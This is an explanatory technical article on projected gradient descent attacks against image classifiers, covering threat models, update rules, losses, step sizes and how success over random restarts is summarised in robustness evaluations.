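# Projected gradient descent attacks with restarts: average and worst-case success, and what they cost to run

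## Adversarial examples and how an attack is scored

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed, within an agreed limit, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. Usually the input is a photograph, and the change is too faint for a person to notice but makes an image classifier mislabel a picture it had labelled correctly. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is the standard method of searching for such changes. It starts from a point near the original image and takes a series of small steps, each in a direction that makes the classifier's answer worse. Because a single search can get stuck, researchers often repeat it from several random starting points, which takes more computing time. They then report either the average result across the searches or whether any search succeeded on each image.

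Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) coined the term "adversarial examples" in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They looked for the smallest change to an image that would make a network output a wrong label of their choosing. An approximate solver found a barely visible change for every image they tried, on every network. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, changes averaging 0.058 per pixel (on a scale where black and white are 0 and 1) reduced one small network's accuracy on its training images to zero. Random noise about five times as large caused errors on only 5% of them. Almost any image therefore has an adversarial example close by, but random noise will rarely find it, so an attacker has to search.

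### What the attacker may do

An attack can only be scored against a threat model, which defines what counts as success. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) divides the threat model into the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. The attacker may aim for any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack).

PGD is a white-box attack, meaning that the attacker has the complete model, including its parameters. This assumption follows an old rule of cryptography that security should not depend on keeping the design secret, because the design will probably leak. A model that withstands a fully informed attacker also withstands one who knows less, but the reverse is not always true.

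Capability comes down to a set of allowed changes. Write the original image as a list of numbers x and the change as another list δ, so that the altered image is x + δ. The perturbation limit, ε, caps the size of δ, and a norm is the rule for measuring that size. Two norms dominate:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest single entry of δ, ignoring its sign. A limit of ε means that no number in the image may move by more than ε, though all of them may move at once.
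- The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length of δ: the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The attacker can spread the change thinly or pile it onto a few pixels.

CIFAR-10, the most common test set in this field, has images of 32 by 32 pixels. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so an image consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 255. The standard ℓ∞ limit is 8/255, which means each number can change by up to 8. A red value of 120, for example, can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. Counting whole numbers only, that gives 17 choices per value and 17^3072 possible images. That total has 3,780 digits, so checking every image is infeasible.

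The standard ℓ2 limit on CIFAR-10 is 0.5, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. Within this limit, an attacker can change every value by about 2.3 steps out of 255, or a single value by half its range. Changing every value by eight steps, the full ℓ∞ limit, gives an ℓ2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 limit, so accuracy under one limit does not indicate accuracy under the other.

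Two more test sets, MNIST and ImageNet, recur. MNIST images have 784 greyscale pixels. Their usual ℓ∞ limit is as high as 0.3 on the 0-to-1 scale because the digits are nearly pure black and white and stay readable. ImageNet contains ordinary photographs in a thousand categories, and its usual limit is 4/255.

These limits are a convenience. A real attacker need not keep every pixel within eight steps of its original value, and Carlini and colleagues concede that the setting is highly restricted. They defend it by arguing that a model that fails against such small changes will almost certainly fail against realistic ones too. The precise definition also makes claims testable.

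### The search as a maximisation

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the attacker's problem in one line:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over every δ in the allowed set S

Here y is the correct label, θ denotes the model's parameters, which the attacker does not change, and L is the loss, which grows as the model's answer gets worse. The usual choice is cross-entropy, the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the correct label.

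The attacker wants a wrong label and uses the loss as an imperfect proxy for it. With ten classes, a loss below ln 2 (about 0.69) means the correct label has more than half the probability, so the answer must be right. If the loss is above ln 10 (about 2.30), the correct label has less than a tenth of the probability and the answer must be wrong. Between these values, the outcome depends on how the remaining probability is divided among the other nine labels.

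To increase the loss, the attacker needs to know how it changes with each number in the image. A forward pass runs the image through the network and computes the loss. A backward pass, or backpropagation, then applies the chain rule of calculus from the loss back to the input. This produces the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss would change with each of the image's 3,072 numbers. Training uses the same procedure to adjust the parameters, which the attacker keeps fixed while changing the image.

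Compute for attacks of this kind is best measured in forward-backward passes, since they account for nearly all of the computation and their number is the same on any hardware. A 20-step search takes 20 passes per image, or 200,000 for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, and every restart adds the same number again. The count is only useful for comparing attacks on the same model, because a pass through a large network takes far more computation than a pass through a small one. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, a 2026 robustness paper, reports results on only a quarter of the CIFAR-10 test images, and gives as the reason that a single adversarial example takes dozens of passes.

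### One step, and training against it

The cheapest gradient attack uses a single pass. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced it as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

The symbol ∇ₓL is the gradient just described, and "sign" keeps only whether each entry is positive or negative. Every number in the image therefore moves by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss.

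Following the gradient works much better than adding random noise of the same size because the small effects of changing each input add up instead of mostly cancelling. Suppose a model's score is a weighted sum of its n inputs, with weights of average size m. Moving every input by ε in the direction given by the sign of its weight shifts the score by ε·m·n. If the directions are random, the typical shift is only about ε·m·√n when the weights are of similar size. For a CIFAR-10 image, √n is about 55, so following the gradient shifts the score about 55 times as far. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks behave linearly enough for this reasoning to apply to them. In their best-known example, an ImageNet classifier labels a picture of a panda "gibbon" after a change of 0.007 per value, about the smallest difference that an 8-bit image file can record.

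FGSM finds the most damaging change within the limit for logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, but may miss it for a deep network, because the gradient describes the loss only close to the original image and FGSM follows it to the edge of the allowed set. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) noted that FGSM was designed for speed rather than optimality, and that a version taking many smaller steps did better. PGD is essentially that version with a random start.

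An attack that needs little computation also makes adversarial training practical as a defence. This means making adversarial examples during training and teaching the model to label them correctly. Goodfellow and colleagues gave equal weight to the ordinary and FGSM versions of each MNIST image, and the error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues later described adversarial training as choosing the parameters that minimise the loss after the attacker has maximised it. At large perturbation limits, the networks they trained on FGSM examples learned to handle FGSM but had no robustness to PGD, so Mądry and colleagues trained on PGD examples instead.

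Adversarial training lowers accuracy on unaltered images. In *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026), 98 adversarially trained CIFAR-10 models correctly label an average of 87.49% of unaltered images and 53.44% of images under ℓ∞ attack. The first figure is about 7.6 points below what the same or similar architectures reach with ordinary training. For 30 ImageNet models, the averages were 73.12% and 46.69%. An ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network in the same family of tests correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered images and 0.00% under attack, so a stronger attack cannot lower its accuracy further. Restarts matter mainly for adversarially trained models, where a large share of the images survive a first attempt.

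### Why a failed attack proves so little

The standard score is robust accuracy. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021), which describes a public leaderboard of defended models, defines it as the share of test inputs that a model labels correctly under every allowed change. Leaving the image unchanged (δ = 0) is allowed, so an image that the model mislabels without any attack counts as an error.

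A model is robust on an image only if it classifies every allowed perturbation of that image correctly. One adversarial example is enough to show that it is not robust, and a single forward pass can confirm the example. A failed search does not prove robustness, because it checks only the points it visited. An exact verifier, a solver that either finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists, could provide that proof, but the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer, and such solvers do not scale to large models. In practice, researchers run an attack, count the images that the model still classifies correctly, and call the result robust accuracy. This is an upper bound on the true value, since the attack may have missed some adversarial examples.

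A small demonstration that Croce and colleagues ship with their software shows this. It uses 50 CIFAR-10 images, of which the network labels 46 correctly. After a basic PGD attack, the network still labels 29 correctly, a robust accuracy of 58%. An improved version of the attack lowers the count to 27, and a follow-up with a different loss lowers it to 26, or 52%. The first attack therefore missed adversarial examples within the limit for at least three of the 29 images.

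In larger tests, too, measured accuracy falls as the attack gets stronger. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network that classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly. They measured its accuracy as 56.1% under FGSM, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. RobustBench later listed the model at 44.04% under AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks that includes two refinements of PGD. (RobustBench gives its clean accuracy as 87.14%, so it may not be the same copy.) Reported accuracy fell by about 12 percentage points from FGSM to AutoAttack, nearly all of it because the stronger attacks searched better.

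One can sometimes show, without running an attack, that a reported accuracy is wrong. Mądry and colleagues point to an earlier defence by Shaham, Yamada and Negahban, which had a reported accuracy of 70% at a limit of 0.7 but was tested only against FGSM. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into the same uniform grey square. The classifier must then give every picture the same answer, so it can be right about at most one class, and the reported 70% reflects the weakness of FGSM.

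The choice of attack can affect rankings as well as absolute numbers. The model at the top of the RobustBench table for CIFAR-10 has a robust accuracy of 73.71%. Another entry, MeanSparse, adds an operation to that network and scores 75.28% under AutoAttack. An attack adapted to the added operation lowers this to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. Bunzel ranks by AutoAttack alone and still puts MeanSparse first. The two models' scores are upper bounds, so their true order is unknown.

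Carlini and colleagues call robustness a "negative goal" because the defender has to show that no attack works, while testing can only show that particular attacks failed. They also warn of gradient masking, in which a model's gradients are misleading or vanish, so gradient-based searches fail even though adversarial examples still exist. Slowing the search is not a defence either. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) write in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that robustness has not increased if two models are equally robust but an adversarial example takes one second to find on one and ten seconds on the other.

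An adversarial example can exist but take a lot of computation to find. When an attack fails on an image, the image may be safe, or the search may have been too weak. Every robust-accuracy figure has this ambiguity because it counts the image as robust in both cases. The simplest way to try to distinguish them is to run PGD again from a new starting point.

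## The PGD attack, step by step

To run PGD once, an attacker needs the model, an image x with its correct label y, the perturbation limit ε, a step size α and a number of steps K. The run then goes like this:

1. Draw a random change δ within the limit, and trim it so that every number in x + δ is still a valid pixel value.
2. Feed x + δ through the model. If the answer is wrong, stop and return x + δ.
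3. Otherwise, compute the gradient of the loss at x + δ.
4. Move δ by α in the direction that raises the loss fastest.
5. If δ has left the allowed set, bring it back to the closest allowed point. This is the projection in the attack's name.
6. Go back to item 2 until δ has moved K times. If the last point does not fool the model either, the run has failed.

The "descent" in the name is misleading, because the attack tries to increase the loss. Mądry and colleagues described the method as descent on the negative loss. In *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (2019), Gowal, Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that their steps are ascent but keep the acronym.

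Only the first item involves chance. Unless the model itself behaves randomly, the starting point determines every later point. PGD's predecessor, the basic iterative method, always starts from the unaltered image, so repeating it gives the same result. With a random start, a second run can end somewhere else. Carlini and colleagues warn that weak forms of adversarial training can leave a network with unhelpful gradients right around each image, and a random start also moves the search away from that region.

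### The update for each norm

Which direction is fastest depends on how the threat model measures size. Write g for the gradient of the loss at x + δ. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the update is

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)

where "clip" replaces any entry above ε with ε and any entry below −ε with −ε. Each entry can move by α without using up room that another entry needs, so all of them move by the full α.

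Under an ℓ2 limit, the entries share one total length. The attacker follows the gradient itself, scaled to length α, and shrinks the result if it is too long:

δ ← δ + α · g / ‖g‖₂

if ‖δ‖₂ > ε, then δ ← ε · δ / ‖δ‖₂

Croce and Hein note in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (2020) that both projections have a closed formula. Computing them therefore adds almost no compute to the forward-backward pass.

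A second clip keeps every pixel value between 0 and 255. Without it, a red value of 250 with a limit of 8 could rise to 258. For ℓ∞, the attacker can merge the two clips because each number has a lowest and a highest allowed value. For ℓ2, the attacker rescales the perturbation first and then clips the pixels. The result stays within the ℓ2 limit because the pixel clip only moves values back towards the original image, but it is not always the nearest allowed point.

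PGD treats pixel values as continuous, but image files store whole numbers, so saving an attacked image means rounding its values. Carlini and Wagner point out in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that this rounding slightly weakens an attack and that most earlier work ignored it. Rounding matters less at the usual ℓ∞ limits, which are whole numbers of pixel levels, because a value that has reached the limit is already a whole number.

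Taking the sign discards information, since an entry with a huge gradient moves no further than one with a tiny gradient. Mądry and colleagues explained that it makes the step size easier to choose. The tuning in *Rethinking PGD Attack* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) is an example. They tuned the step size for sign updates over a range from 0.2ε to 2ε, but for raw gradients they had to search from 1 to 10,000 and beyond.

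Yang and colleagues also compared sign and raw-gradient updates on an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network at the standard ℓ∞ limit. After seven steps, sign updates pushed 86.9% of pixel values to the edge of their allowed range and lowered accuracy to 43.19%. Raw gradients pushed 59.1% to the edge and lowered accuracy to 44.54%. They conclude that sign updates work better because more values reach the edge. That can only be part of the explanation, because their own method, which uses raw gradients and keeps an unclipped copy of δ, lowered accuracy further, to 42.88%, with only 70.6% of values at the edge.

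### A worked example

Take a model with just two inputs, and let the margin m be the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any other label. The model is right while m is positive and wrong once m is negative. Suppose that

m = 0.2 + 2δ₁ − δ₂

with an ℓ∞ limit of ε = 0.1 and a step size of α = 0.04. Both inputs are far enough from black and white that the pixel clip plays no part. The attacker wants m to fall, so the loss is −m. Its gradient is (−2, 1) everywhere, and the sign of that is (−1, 1). Each step therefore subtracts 0.04 from δ₁ and adds 0.04 to δ₂, which lowers the margin by 0.12 until the limit gets in the way. From a random start at (0.05, −0.02), the run looks like this:

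| Step | δ₁ | δ₂ | Margin m |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.05 | −0.02 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.20 |
| 2 | −0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| 3 | −0.07 | 0.10 | −0.04 |
| 4 | −0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

The random start made the attacker's position worse, raising the margin from 0.20 on the unaltered input to 0.32. The attack succeeds at step 3, and a run that checks for success would stop there. If the run continues, the fourth step moves δ to (−0.11, 0.14), and clipping brings it back to (−0.10, 0.10). The margin is lowest at this corner of the allowed square, so further steps leave δ unchanged.

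With an ℓ2 limit of 0.1, the allowed set is a disc instead of a square. Each step now has length 0.04 along the direction (−2, 1), and the margins are 0.32, 0.23, 0.14, 0.05 and −0.02. The fourth step takes the perturbation to a length of 0.106, and the projection shrinks it to 0.1. The attack only just succeeds, because the lowest margin anywhere in the disc is about −0.024.

On this model, one FGSM step from the unaltered input would have reached the corner of the square. Every PGD run also ends in that corner if it has enough steps, so restarts would add nothing. On a deep network, recomputing the gradient after each short step lets the search follow a curved path, and different starts can lead to different peaks of the loss.

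### Step size and step count

The simplest requirement is that a run has enough steps to move a number from one end of its allowed range to the other, as some starts may require. That distance is 2ε, so it takes 2ε/α steps, which is five in the example. A three-step run from the worst start, (0.10, −0.10), would end with a margin of 0.14 and fail, although adversarial examples exist.

An experiment in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) shows that PGD can be weaker than single-step FGSM when its steps are too small to reach the perturbation limit. The target was a small neural network that classifies computer-network traffic, and the score was its accuracy averaged over a range of limits up to 0.30, so a lower score means a stronger attack. FGSM scored 0.713. Ten PGD steps of 0.01, which can change an input value by at most 0.10, scored 0.761. With steps of 0.02 the score was 0.724, and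 with steps of 0.05, which are large enough to reach the 0.30 limit, it was 0.679. Doubling the step size again, to 0.10, lowered the score by only another 0.005.

Large steps cause a different problem by jumping over the peak. If the loss in the example still rises as δ₁ falls, but is highest where δ₂ is 0.05, then with a step of 0.04, δ₁ settles at −0.10 while δ₂ jumps back and forth, say between 0.03 and 0.07. Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) found in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* that PGD with a fixed step often gets caught in such cycles at the edge of the allowed set. In one two-point cycle on a CIFAR-10 model, the cosine similarity between successive sign vectors settled near 0.7, which means about 15% of the entries changed sign at every step and the rest kept the same sign.

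Smaller steps reduce the jumping but need more passes to cover the same distance. One compromise is to start with large steps and shrink them. Gowal and colleagues usually begin with a step of 0.1 and cut it tenfold halfway through the run and again at three quarters. They also replace the sign step with Adam, an optimiser that adjusts its movement using past gradients. They report that the common recipe of sign steps of about ε/10 with cross-entropy was suboptimal on every dataset and model they had tested over the previous year. Croce and Hein's version adapts the step size to the progress of the run.

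Extra steps bring quickly diminishing returns. In the experiment by Yang and colleagues, accuracy after each of the seven sign steps was 65.51%, 52.80%, 46.74%, 44.89%, 43.84%, 43.43% and 43.19%. The second step broke another 12.7% of the images and the seventh only 0.24%. A flat curve is good evidence that more steps from the same start with the same step size would gain little. It is weaker evidence that no adversarial example remains, because the curve is also flat when the search is cycling.

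Carlini and colleagues recommend doubling the number of steps to check that the attack does not break more images. This check can expose serious errors. In *Indicators of Attack Failure*, Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) re-tested a defence that combines several networks. Its designers had evaluated it with ten PGD steps. With 100 steps, its accuracy on 100 images fell from 48% to 0%.

### When to stop and what to return

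A run can stop as soon as it succeeds, which usually takes only a few steps on an undefended model. Doldo and colleagues attacked an ordinary ImageNet network with steps of ε/4, and the median image took three steps. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) recorded the step at which 20-step runs first succeeded, using 3,000 images per model from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. At a limit of 0.1, the ordinarily trained network typically failed after the first step. A network adversarially trained at that limit failed at scattered steps or not at all, and one trained at 0.2 mostly withstood all 20 steps. The experiment used one small architecture and an easy dataset, but it fits the ImageNet result.

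Checking for success at every step takes almost no extra computation, because the forward pass that begins each step already produces the model's prediction. Only the final point needs an extra pass. But Doldo and colleagues found that the PGD code in three widely used libraries, Foolbox, CleverHans and ART, always ran every step without checking along the way.

A robust image never triggers the success check, so its run normally continues to the end. Doldo and colleagues added a second stopping rule for this case. If δ returns to exactly an earlier point, the gradient and all later steps will repeat, so the run can stop without changing the result. This requires a fixed step size and no momentum, since momentum would let earlier steps affect the next one.

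The search can jump around, so its last point may not be its best one. Pintor and colleagues found that the PGD code in Foolbox, CleverHans, ART and Torchattacks returned the last point even when only an earlier one had fooled the model. On one defence with a very noisy loss surface, this happened for 23% of the images, which the evaluation then wrongly counted as robust.

The remedy is to keep the best point found so far, as Gowal and colleagues do across all steps and restarts. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) likewise checks every step of every restart, and counts an image as robust only if no step succeeds.

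### Cross-entropy and margin losses

PGD climbs whatever loss the attacker chooses. The two usual choices both start from the logits, the raw scores z₁, …, z_C that a network computes for its C labels. The network turns them into probabilities with the softmax formula, p_i = e^(z_i) / Σ_j e^(z_j). The losses are

cross-entropy: −log p_y = −z_y + log Σ_j e^(z_j)

margin: max_{i≠y} z_i − z_y

The margin loss is m from the worked example with its sign reversed. It is positive exactly when the model's answer is wrong, whereas a middling cross-entropy can occur whether the answer is right or wrong. Many papers call the margin loss the Carlini-Wagner or CW loss. Carlini and Wagner compared seven objectives and found a targeted version of this one the most effective, though their attack looked for the smallest successful change instead of working within a fixed limit.

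Evidence is mixed on whether cross-entropy or the margin loss works better within a fixed limit. On the MNIST network that Mądry and colleagues trained, 40 steps lowered accuracy to 93.2% with cross-entropy and 94.0% with the margin loss. Gowal and colleagues found the two about equal on most models, with the margin loss slightly ahead on some. When Croce and Hein tested 43 defended models with a version of PGD that uses momentum, accuracy averaged 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with the margin loss. If the losses are about equal on most models, this gap probably comes from a minority on which cross-entropy does much worse.

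The gradient of cross-entropy shows how that can happen:

∇CE = −(1 − p_y) ∇z_y + Σ_{i≠y} p_i ∇z_i

The probabilities of the wrong labels add up to 1 − p_y, so one can regroup the terms:

∇CE = Σ_{i≠y} p_i (∇z_i − ∇z_y)

Each bracket is the direction that raises one wrong label's score relative to the correct label's, and its weight is the probability the model gives that wrong label. If the model gives the correct label a probability of 0.999, the weights sum to 0.001.

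A small gradient is not a problem by itself, because the sign step ignores its size. But if the computer rounds the gradient to exactly zero, its sign is also zero and δ does not change.

Suppose the correct label's logit leads the runner-up's by 5. The runner-up then has a probability of about 0.7%, which leaves a usable cross-entropy gradient. Multiplying every logit by 100 keeps the labels in the same order, so the model gives the same answer to every image and is exactly as robust as before. But the lead is now 500, and the runner-up's probability is about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive number in 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the probability as zero, the gradient becomes zero, and the attack cannot change the image. The gradient of the margin loss is ∇z_i − ∇z_y, where i is the leading wrong label and y is the correct one. It has no probability factor, and multiplying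 it by 100 does not change its sign.

Defensive distillation, an early defence, worked in much the same way. It divided a network's logits by a constant, often 100, during training and removed the division afterwards. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to an average of 5.8 for an ordinary network and 482 for a distilled one. When Pintor and colleagues re-tested the defence with an attack that worked directly on the logits, accuracy fell from 95% to 1%. Croce and Hein found the same problem in a CIFAR-10 model from 2019. Almost every entry of its cross-entropy gradient was zero, and dividing the logits by a constant was enough to make PGD effective again.

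Rescaling the logits does not always work. Carlini and Wagner report that dividing them by the same constant did not fix FGSM on distilled networks, and they could not explain why. A sufficiently extreme rescaling could in principle disrupt the margin loss too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed a loss that divides the margin by another difference of logits, so that the scale cancels out.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

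The updates so far are untargeted. For a targeted attack, the attacker picks a label t and lowers the loss for t, which means replacing y with t and stepping in the opposite direction:

δ ← clip(δ − α · sign(∇L(θ, x + δ, t)), −ε, ε)

*Adversarial examples in the physical world* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) used the targeted form of the attack because untargeted errors on ImageNet can be uninteresting, such as confusing two breeds of sled dog. It targeted the label to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which produces more striking mistakes.

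Reaching one particular label is harder than reaching any wrong label, so a targeted attack succeeds less often when only the chosen label counts. Targeted runs can still help an attacker who would accept any error. An untargeted run on the margin loss moves toward whichever wrong label currently scores highest, and that label may be unreachable within the limit even when another is reachable. Carlini and Wagner therefore regard an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for trying every target in turn, which would take nine runs per image on CIFAR-10 and 999 on ImageNet. On the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, a targeted 40-step attack reduced accuracy to 92.7%, slightly lower than the 93.2% under the untargeted attack.

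Carlini and Wagner also report "best case", "average case" and "worst case" results, but these terms refer to the target label (the easiest, a random one and the hardest), not to restarts.

### From the basic iterative method to "PGD-40 with 5 restarts"

Kurakin and colleagues turned FGSM into an iterative attack in 2016. Their basic iterative method starts from the original image, changes each value by one pixel level per step, and clips after every step. They set the number of steps to the smaller of ε + 4 and 1.25ε, which they judged enough to reach the limit with a manageable amount of computation. In tests on 50,000 ImageNet pictures, FGSM roughly halved the network's accuracy even at the smallest limits. The iterative method reduced accuracy more than FGSM at limits below 48 pixel levels, but raising the limit further did not make it more effective.

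Mądry and colleagues recognised this procedure as projected gradient descent, a standard method for optimisation under constraints, and started it from random points. Carlini and Wagner had already used several random starts per image to avoid getting stuck. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better, partly because 100,000 restarts on the same image ended at similar losses.

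BIM, I-FGSM and FGSM^k are all still used as names for the iterative sign attack. Carlini and colleagues call BIM nearly identical to PGD apart from PGD's random first step, and advise against counting the two as separate tests of a defence.

The settings differ more than the names suggest. The last column below gives the greatest distance that any number can travel during a run.

| Attack | Start | Limit ε | Step α | Steps K | Reach |
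|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, ImageNet | original image | 8 | 1 | 10 | 1.25ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | random | 0.3 | 0.01 | 40 | 1.33ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 training | random | 8 | 2 | 7 | 1.75ε |
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 testing | random | 8 | 2 | 20 | 5ε |
| Durgule, Fashion-MNIST | random | 0.1 | 0.025 | 20 | 5ε |

A search that starts from the original image needs to move each pixel by at most ε, but one that starts from a random point may need to move it by up to 2ε. The seven-step attack falls slightly short of that distance, and the MNIST attack also falls short. The shortfall matters less on MNIST because a pure black or white pixel can change in only one direction from its original value, which halves its range. Even so, raising the number of steps from 40 to 100 on MNIST lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 91.8%.

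"PGD-40" means PGD with K = 40 steps. "PGD-40 with 5 restarts" means five runs of 40 steps, each from a new random start, or up to 200 forward-backward passes per image. The restart count normally includes the first run, and Mądry and colleagues list a single run as one restart. They used only single runs during training, because each image comes up many times, always with a new random start.

Shorthand such as PGD-40 omits the step size, the loss, the type of start and the choice of which point to return. Any of these can change the result, so two PGD-40 figures may not be comparable. *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* includes the step size, writing PG(η, τ, ρ) for an attack with step size η, τ steps and ρ restarts. Neither notation specifies how to combine the runs into one score when some break an image and others do not.

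## Average and worst-case success over restarts

Suppose an attacker runs PGD R times on each of N images. The result is a table of successes and failures, and there are three common ways to reduce it to one number. In this invented example, five images get four runs each, and a 1 marks a run that fooled the model:

| Image | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
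| B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| E | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average over restarts is the share of ones in the whole table, which is 8 out of 20, or 40%. The best single run is the column with the most ones, run 3, which fooled the model on three of the five images, or 60%. The worst case over restarts, meaning worst for the defender, is the share of rows with at least one 1, which is four out of five, or 80%. The corresponding robust accuracies are 60%, 40% and 20%.

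Write s_ij = 1 if run j succeeds on image i, and 0 if it fails. Then

average = (1/NR) Σ_i Σ_j s_ij

best single run = max_j (1/N) Σ_i s_ij

worst case = (1/N) Σ_i max_j s_ij

An image that the model mislabels without any attack counts as a success in every run, so subtracting each success rate from 100% gives a robust accuracy.

The success rate of the best single run is always at least as high as the average over runs, because it is the highest of the rates being averaged. The worst-case success rate is at least as high as the best run's, because every image that run breaks also counts towards the worst case.

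The success rate of the best single run depends on how the runs are numbered, which is arbitrary. Each run on each image begins from its own random start, so run 3 on image B and run 3 on image D share only a number. Reordering the runs within each row doesn't change the average or the worst case, but in this table it can change the best single run's success rate to anywhere from 40% to 80%.

### Computing the summaries with a library

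SecML-Torch, an open-source library for testing the security of machine-learning models, has a tutorial on restarts. Condensed and slightly adapted, the calculation is:

```
runs       = [pgd(model, images) for _ in range(R)]
accuracies = [Accuracy()(model, run) for run in runs]

average    = sum(accuracies) / R
best_run   = min(accuracies)
worst_case = AccuracyEnsemble()(model, runs)
```

These are accuracies, so the most successful run is the one with the lowest value. The last line counts an image as correct only if the model labels it correctly in every run. A companion function, EnsembleSuccessRate, reports this result as a success rate instead of an accuracy, and SecML-Torch's *secmlt.metrics package* documents it as the worst case over several runs.

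SecML-Torch's *Restarts and Ensembles* attacks 20 CIFAR-10 images in three runs of 20 steps each, with an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255. The network labels 19 of the images correctly before the attack and none of them after any run, so all three summaries agree and restarts make no difference. The tutorial describes the network as robust, but it behaves like an undefended one.

The library can also keep, for each image, the perturbed version with the highest loss across the runs. Measuring accuracy on these versions can miss successful attacks. Suppose one run lowers the correct label's probability to 0.30 while no other label exceeds 0.10, and a second run leaves it at 0.45 but raises a wrong label to 0.50. The cross-entropy losses are 1.20 and 0.80. Selecting by loss keeps the first version, which the model still labels correctly, so the image counts as robust even though the second run succeeded.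 Checking the predicted labels in every run avoids this error.

Users also have to ask for restarts. SecML-Torch's wrapper for another PGD implementation has a restart setting with a default of 1.

### What restarts do to one image

The starting point determines the rest of a run, so the single-run success probability p is the share of starting points from which a run succeeds. If the attacker draws starting points uniformly from the allowed set, p is the fraction of the set's volume that lies in successful basins of attraction. This probability depends on both the model and the attack, so using a different loss or more steps can change p for the same network.

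The starts are independent, so all R runs fail with probability (1 − p)^R. At least one succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − p)^R

With p = 0.2, ten runs all fail with probability 0.8^10, or 10.7%, and at least one succeeds 89.3% of the time.

Gowal and colleagues give a small example using a linear classifier with one input number and three labels. Only one of the two wrong labels can be reached within the limit, and it lies at the left end of the allowed range. A run that starts in the left half moves towards this label and succeeds, while a run that starts in the right half moves towards the unreachable label and gets stuck. So p is 0.5, and two runs succeed 75% of the time. In a harder version, two runs succeed only 25% of the time, so p is about 0.13.

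### What restarts do to a whole test set

Each image has its own probability, p_i. On average over the random starts, the summaries come out as

expected average = (1/N) Σ_i p_i

expected worst case = (1/N) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^R]

The best single run has no such simple formula, but on a large test set it stays close to the average. If every image has p = 0.2, the share of 10,000 images that a run breaks has a standard deviation of 0.4 percentage points. The best of ten runs typically breaks about 20.6%, compared with 89.3% for the worst case. With 100 images, the share varies more between runs and the best of ten typically breaks about 26%, while with one image the best single run and the worst case are the same.

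Two models can both have an average of 20% but different worst cases, and a single run cannot distinguish them. On Model A, every image has p = 0.2, so ten runs break 89.3% of the images. On Model B, a fifth of the images have p = 1 and the rest have p = 0, so every run breaks the same fifth, and the worst case stays at 20% however many runs the attacker adds.

Real test sets presumably fall between these extremes. The table below adds two intermediate cases. In one, p is spread evenly between 0 and 1. In the other, p has density 0.25·p^(−0.75), so most images have a low p and the average is again 20%.

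| How p varies across images | Average | Worst case, R = 2 | R = 10 | R = 100 | R = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: always 0.2 | 20% | 36% | 89.3% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| Model B: a fifth at 1, the rest at 0 | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Evenly spread from 0 to 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 90.9% | 99.0% | 99.9% |
| Mostly close to 0 | 20% | 28.9% | 49.8% | 71.4% | 83.9% |

### Images that almost never break

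When p is evenly spread from 0 to 1, the share of images that survive R runs is the integral of (1 − p)^R, which equals 1/(R + 1). The attacker must then roughly double the total number of runs to halve the number of survivors. On Model A, about three extra runs are enough, however many the attacker has already made.

The decline is slow even though the chance of surviving falls exponentially for each image with p above 0. Images with a high p tend to break early, so the average p of those that remain keeps falling. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) gives this explanation for the same pattern in language models that make repeated attempts at a task. In the evenly spread case, an image that has survived k runs breaks on the next one with probability 1/(k + 2), which is 1% after 98 runs.

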